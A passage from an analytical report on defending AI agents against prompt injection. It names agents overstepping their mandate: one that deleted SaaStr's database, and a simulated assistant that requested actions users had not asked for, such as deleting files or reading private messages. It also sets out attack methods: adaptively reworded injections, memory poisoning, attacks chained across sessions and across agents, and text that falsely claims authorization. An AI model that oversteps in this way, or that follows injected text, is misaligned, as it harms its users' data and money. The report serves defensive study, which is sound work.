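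These attacks all used a fixed template. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, instead gave an automated attacker six rounds to improve its text and told it only whether earlier versions had worked. Against PIGuard, a filter that scans incoming text, the success rate on one model rose from zero to 28%. The rates for Progent and DRIFT on the same model stayed below 8%. CaMeL and ROPE, a newer system created by some of the same researchers, check where data came from, so rewording an attack doesn't help as long as their rules are right. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks.

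Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when users left more decisions to the agent. Without a defense, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini worked 87.5% of the time when the request was open-ended, such as "do everything on my to-do list", and at most 63.9% of the time when the user named the action. Much of this gap remained when filters faced the adaptive attack. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, success stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request, often because these systems restricted the agent to reading when the user had named no action. This restriction protects careless users but also prevents the agent from completing the tasks on the list.

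Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test of Progent with a small open model, using an attack adapted to influence the model that writes Progent's rules. Before the attack was adapted, Progent reduced its success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adapted attack succeeded slightly less often, at 2.6%, probably because the gentler wording meant to get past the rules also made the agent less likely to obey. With Progent, task completion under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the system made about 15 times as many calls to a model.

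Progent's results vary widely between studies. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, ran it on the AgentDyn tasks, attacks succeeded in 66 of 560 cases with GPT-4o-mini but in 510 of 560 with Qwen3.5. Without any defense, only 180 attacks succeeded on Qwen3.5. A defense that restricts tool calls shouldn't make an agent so much easier to hijack, so a fault in the setup seems likely. The researchers were also comparing Progent with their own system. Even so, the result suggests that a defense can fail badly when someone other than its designers installs it.

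Wang and colleagues got the same result for CaMeL, which completed none of the 60 tasks and let through none of the 560 attacks. In their own approach, a model repeatedly rewrites the program around the agent and keeps versions that still complete tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut attack success from 50.4% to 3.0% without reducing the number of completed tasks. But the approach used results on AgentDyn to choose each new version, so the final program may be tailored to that benchmark.

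A third approach is to have a second model check each action. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the second model from seeing the web pages and emails that the agent reads, which makes it harder for an attacker to mislead both. They report an attack success rate of 0.65% and a drop of only 1.45 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. But when they planted attacks in tool results, six of their seven methods worked less than 4% of the time even on an undefended agent. All seven used fixed, handwritten text, so the test doesn't measure how well the system resists an attacker who adapts.

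Defenses outside the model have generally held up better than filters against attackers who adapt, though they sometimes block most of the agent's work. Narisetty and colleagues warn that nobody has yet attacked these external defenses as systematically as other researchers attacked the twelve earlier defenses.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who can't rebuild an agent around CaMeL may want a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that an agent may have:

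- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or another reliable check.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes making changes as well as communicating, so it covers both destruction and theft. A developer could make a mail agent meet the rule by restricting it to mail from trusted senders, running it on test data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients.

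Conffab's repost of *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a Meta diagram that labels any two of three properties "Safe" and all three together "Danger", but each pair is unsafe in some cases.

Meta's rule allows an agent to read a stranger's email and the company's accounts if it can't change or send anything. A treasurer who asks this agent for a supplier's bank details might still pay the wrong account if the stranger's email caused the agent to give the wrong details. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false answers, which it counts among the less serious results of prompt injection. They usually are less serious, but not when the person reading them can transfer $2 million.

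An agent with only properties A and C has no private data but can act on what strangers write. The agent that organizes a charity's published photographs seems to fit this description, and it could delete the whole archive. Meta could reply that an archive with no backup is a sensitive system, so this agent has all three properties. That reading makes the rule stricter, but developers then have to decide how much damage makes a system sensitive before applying it.

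An agent with both B and C is dangerous even if no attacker can reach it, as when one deleted SaaStr's database. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes. Such an agent can also be open to attack if its developer trusts the wrong sources. For example, a thief may control a close friend's email account, or the friend may forward a hostile message without reading it.

The rule applies only within a single session, which leaves another gap. On Monday, an agent with A and C could browse the web and save a note to its memory. On Tuesday, the same agent could read that note in a session with B and C. Each session follows the rule if the developer treats the agent's own notes as trusted, but together they let a stranger's text influence an agent that can read private data and send it out.

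The rule is still useful because a developer can apply it in a few minutes and it identifies the agents most likely to leak data. It is better for rejecting designs than for approving them. Under the rule, the riskiest agents, those with all three properties, depend on a supervisor who may not be paying attention.

### People who approve by habit

Requiring a user to approve an agent's actions protects them only if they refuse the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, people approve 97% of the permission requests they get from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Most of these requests are probably for routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test of their care would include commands they ought to refuse.

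Hyrax reports that in a test run by Anthropic, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. If people caught the classifier's misses at the same 13.6% rate, having them check its decisions would reduce the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11% to about 9.5%.

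In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team plans, while large companies still had to switch it on. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer automatic review, since it reports that teams using it complete about 25% more code changes. Still, there is strong evidence that tired people review poorly. It is less clear how well the classifier would do against an attack designed around it.

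Tiredness may not be the only problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. With no attacker involved, the assistant made 18 requests, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as requests to read private messages or buy access to an airport lounge.

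People who reviewed every action still approved 40% of those seven actions. Excluding a harmless phone call to check a flight, which nearly everyone allowed, the rate was still 32%. More than a third of this group let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer requests, about 11 instead of 18, but approved two-thirds of the excessive ones that reached them. They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Some may have relaxed because they had already set rules. Reducing the number of requests is therefore not enough to make people careful. However, these participants had nothing real to lose, and some may just have wanted the lounge pass.

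Approval requests can also be hard to judge, even for an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the request gave too little information. Agents often display a proposed command instead of its effect on the user's files, and a short command can start a long program that the user never sees. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone, which would let people focus on the few requests where a mistake is permanent.

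Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss harm that results from combining them. Reading a file and sending a message may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other can leak the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes an approval screen that connects each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined result.

People may be better at reviewing plans than individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with about 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concern how to write the software rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans before answering. A system could ask for approval of the plan once and then have software enforce it. But even an attentive reviewer can fail. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher,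 fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

### OpenAI's limits on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective attacks on agents now resemble the tricks people use on human staff. It compares an agent to a customer service worker, whose employer limits the refunds they can give because it expects some customers to lie about damaged goods. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the same job would need and applying those to the agent.

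OpenAI looks for places in ChatGPT where untrusted content could lead to a dangerous action, such as sending information to a third party. Its Safe Url feature tries to detect when a web request would include something the assistant learned during the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. This is more flexible than a list of approved sites because it checks the information being sent as well as the destination. But it has to recognize private information in the request, and users asked for confirmation often approve by habit.

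OpenAI says that most attacks it sees fail because its models refuse them. It gives no figure for how often Safe Url misses a leak, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it adds. But OpenAI describes an attack on an earlier version that worked half the time in testing, which supports its view that refusals aren't enough. It expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but says using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

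### Memory that keeps an attack alive

An agent's memory can turn one successful attack into many. For example, researchers at Varonis planted text in Copilot Personal's memory that later led it to dismiss a known software vulnerability.

A single hostile page can plant a false memory in an assistant. If the user has ten conversations a day with the assistant and discovers the memory after 30 days, the attacker has had 300 opportunities to influence an answer. The user may also ask about something far more important on the twentieth day than on the day of the attack. A self-driving car that stores a false sign has a similar problem, but it usually discards the sign after passing it.

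Memory also puts time between an attack and its effects. By the time the assistant gives a bad answer, the page that caused it may have changed or disappeared. An investigator who looks only at that day's conversation will find nothing hostile.

A safer design labels each memory with its source and treats text from outside as untrusted in every later session. This protection depends on correct labeling. Narisetty and colleagues note that one such system treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. An assistant that saves only what the user explicitly asks it to would avoid much of the problem but would be less convenient.

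### Agents that infect other agents

A hijacked agent can also pass hostile text to other agents, even in the dual LLM design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the model without tools may still draft a reply to a coworker, which can contain instructions for the coworker's assistant. The coworker's system may trust that reply more than a stranger's email because it comes from inside the company.

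Whether such an attack spreads depends on how many agents each hijacked agent reaches (k) and the chance that each of those becomes hijacked too (p). On average, one hijacked agent produces R more. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the expected total is

$$R = kp, \qquad 1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

In a hypothetical system where each compromised agent writes to 50 others and the attack works 1% of the time, each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.5 more (R = 0.5), and the expected total is two agents, including the first. At a 1.8% success rate, R is 0.9 and the expected total is ten. At 3%, R is 1.5, and the attack can keep spreading until there are no new agents to reach. A model that looks only slightly worse in a test could therefore allow a far larger outbreak.

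The operator can also reduce k by limiting how many others each agent may write to without approval. With a limit of 20, an attack that works 3% of the time has an R of 0.6 and an expected total of 2.5 hijacked agents. The limit mainly inconveniences people who send newsletters or large invitations. These figures overstate the spread where agents share contacts, since the attack will keep reaching agents it has already hijacked.

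Software can also track untrusted content as it passes between agents and block harmful uses of it. In *SafeFlow* (2026), between 21% and 25% of attacks still succeeded against this approach when attackers tried to hide where content came from, split an attack among several agents, or disguise the tool they were using. The system uses a model to reconstruct what happened, and hostile text can affect that model. Text that falsely claimed authorization raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%.

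### Shared keys and copied designs

Agents that share an access key can extend an attack even if they never communicate. Suppose a company has ten agents, each responsible for one customer's records, and each has a 1% chance per year of being hijacked. With separate keys, a hijacker gets one customer's records. If all ten share a key, hijacking any one of them exposes every customer's records, and the chance of that happening in a given year is about 9.6%. The expected number of exposed customers rises from 0.1 to nearly 1 per year, although no agent has become easier to hijack.

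A shared key also makes it harder to respond to an attack. The log shows the key but not which agent used it, and canceling the key stops all ten agents. Separate keys take more work to manage, and a company that already struggles to keep track of one may lose track of ten. Cline lost track of its keys and deleted the wrong one.

Automatic approval increases the damage by giving an attacker more time. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent take every action without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. This removes the review of each action, unlike Anthropic's classifier, which reviews actions in the user's place. An agent that takes four actions a minute can take nearly 2,000 in the eight hours a user is asleep. A limit on deletions or payments per hour would still apply during that time.

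Customers who use the same ready-made agent share its default settings. If isolation is off by default, as it is in OpenClaw, most copies will probably run without it. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft could with EchoLeak, while people who install an agent on their own machines may wait months before they update it.

When many companies use the same product, attackers can also practice on it. A company may lock out a sender after twenty failed attempts, but an attacker who buys the product can fail a thousand times on their own copy without triggering that lockout, then send the company one message that works. The company's best protection is a safeguard the attacker's copy lacks, such as its own list of approved recipients or a spending limit at its bank.
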